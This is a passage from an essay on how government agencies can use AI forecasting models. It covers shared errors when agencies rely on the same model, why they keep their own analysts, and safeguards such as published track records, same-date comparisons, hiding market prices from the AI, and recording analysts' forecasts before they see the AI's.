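Several agencies can make the same mistake without anyone manipulating anything. Suppose three agencies each have a 10% chance of missing the signs of an epidemic. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the signs one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same model and the mistakes come from that model, all three miss the signs one time in ten. Using models from different companies helps less than it seems to, since the three models in Spiro's test were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

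A health ministry that puts the risk at 10% may also feel reassured when the finance ministry gives the same figure, without knowing that both asked the same AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how many agencies are in this position, and ministries that don't track their own use of AI may not know either. The comparison by RAND, Glimt and Metaculus is a better model for checking a forecast, because a different group of people answers the question on each site.

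The results of Bernanke and Woodford and of Bond and colleagues give an agency reasons to keep its own expertise even if outside forecasts are excellent. The agency needs to know how its own actions will change the outcome, and to tell apart cases that look the same from outside. Agencies will be more tempted to cut analysts as AI forecasts get better and cheaper. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that it is strange to spend so much time improving human judgment when AI may soon be as good as the best people. He has a point, but only for questions that resemble those in the tournaments.

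These theoretical results about information don't measure what happens to analysts who use AI, and they don't show how many analysts an agency needs. They do suggest which skills to keep. An engineer who knows which dam has a crack is harder to replace than an analyst who estimates the chance of an election result.

CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report for two British intelligence bodies, concluded that analysts who avoid AI may miss patterns in data that no person has time to read. It also found that AI adds uncertainty to an assessment, so the people who receive the assessment need to know how much of it came from AI. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the Harvard panel, wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision" and a person to be responsible after that. This makes a person accountable for the decision, but an official who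 can't judge the forecast adds little judgment by approving it.

### Safeguards

A published track record is the most basic protection. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, shows forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. The page gives the reasoning behind each AI forecast and keeps questions listed after they resolve or Metaculus cancels them, so failed forecasts stay visible.

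A fair comparison requires forecasts made on the same date, because later forecasters have seen more news. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June and FutureSearch between 7 and 27 July, while the Metaculus figures come from 11 August. Bright Line Watch states these dates, and an agency running its own test could avoid the problem by collecting all forecasts on the same day.

An agency also needs enough questions near its own threshold. Suppose it wants to know whether events that a forecaster puts at 28% really happen 33% of the time. The difference reaches two standard errors when

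2 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n) = 0.05, which gives n of about 340.

Although 340 is a lot of floods, an AI can answer that many questions about different rivers in a day, and the questions can be about past events if the AI can't look up what happened. Questions on which the agency acted are harder to use, because once the barriers are up, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened without them.

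Scoring an AI against the market price shows whether it adds anything to what the agency could read for free. The agency should hide the price from the AI so that the score reflects the AI's own research, because an AI that needs the price to do well is of little use on questions that have no market. An AI that only matches the market without seeing the price may still be a good purchase, since the agency can use it on the thousands of local questions that markets don't cover.

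Independent sources protect against both shared mistakes and manipulation. To check that its sources are independent, an agency can ask each supplier which model it uses and whether it looks at market prices. It can also investigate when a gap suddenly opens between the market price and forecasts made without it. If the price jumps to 31 cents while three such forecasts stay at 28%, the gap is worth checking before the flood agency spends $30 million.

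Agencies can also have analysts write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk is 20% and the AI's forecast is 40%. If the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is about 30%, and the disagreement is a reason to recheck both forecasts. If she sees the AI's forecast first and settles on 38%, her manager sees two forecasts that nearly agree, and most of what she knew is lost. Metaculus hides its crowd forecast at first for the same reason.

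After a few hundred questions, the agency can also use the written forecasts to find out whether its analysts improve on the AI and on which subjects. Writing the forecasts takes a few minutes per question. The comparison fails if analysts privately ask a chatbot before writing anything down, which is hard to prevent and more tempting if the agency ranks them by accuracy.

Openness can conflict with protection from manipulation. If the flood agency announces that it acts when the forecast reaches 30%, a manipulator knows how far to push the price. If it keeps the rule secret, the public can't check whether it followed the forecast. A reasonable compromise is to record the forecasts, the threshold and the decision at the time, and publish all three once the river has gone down.
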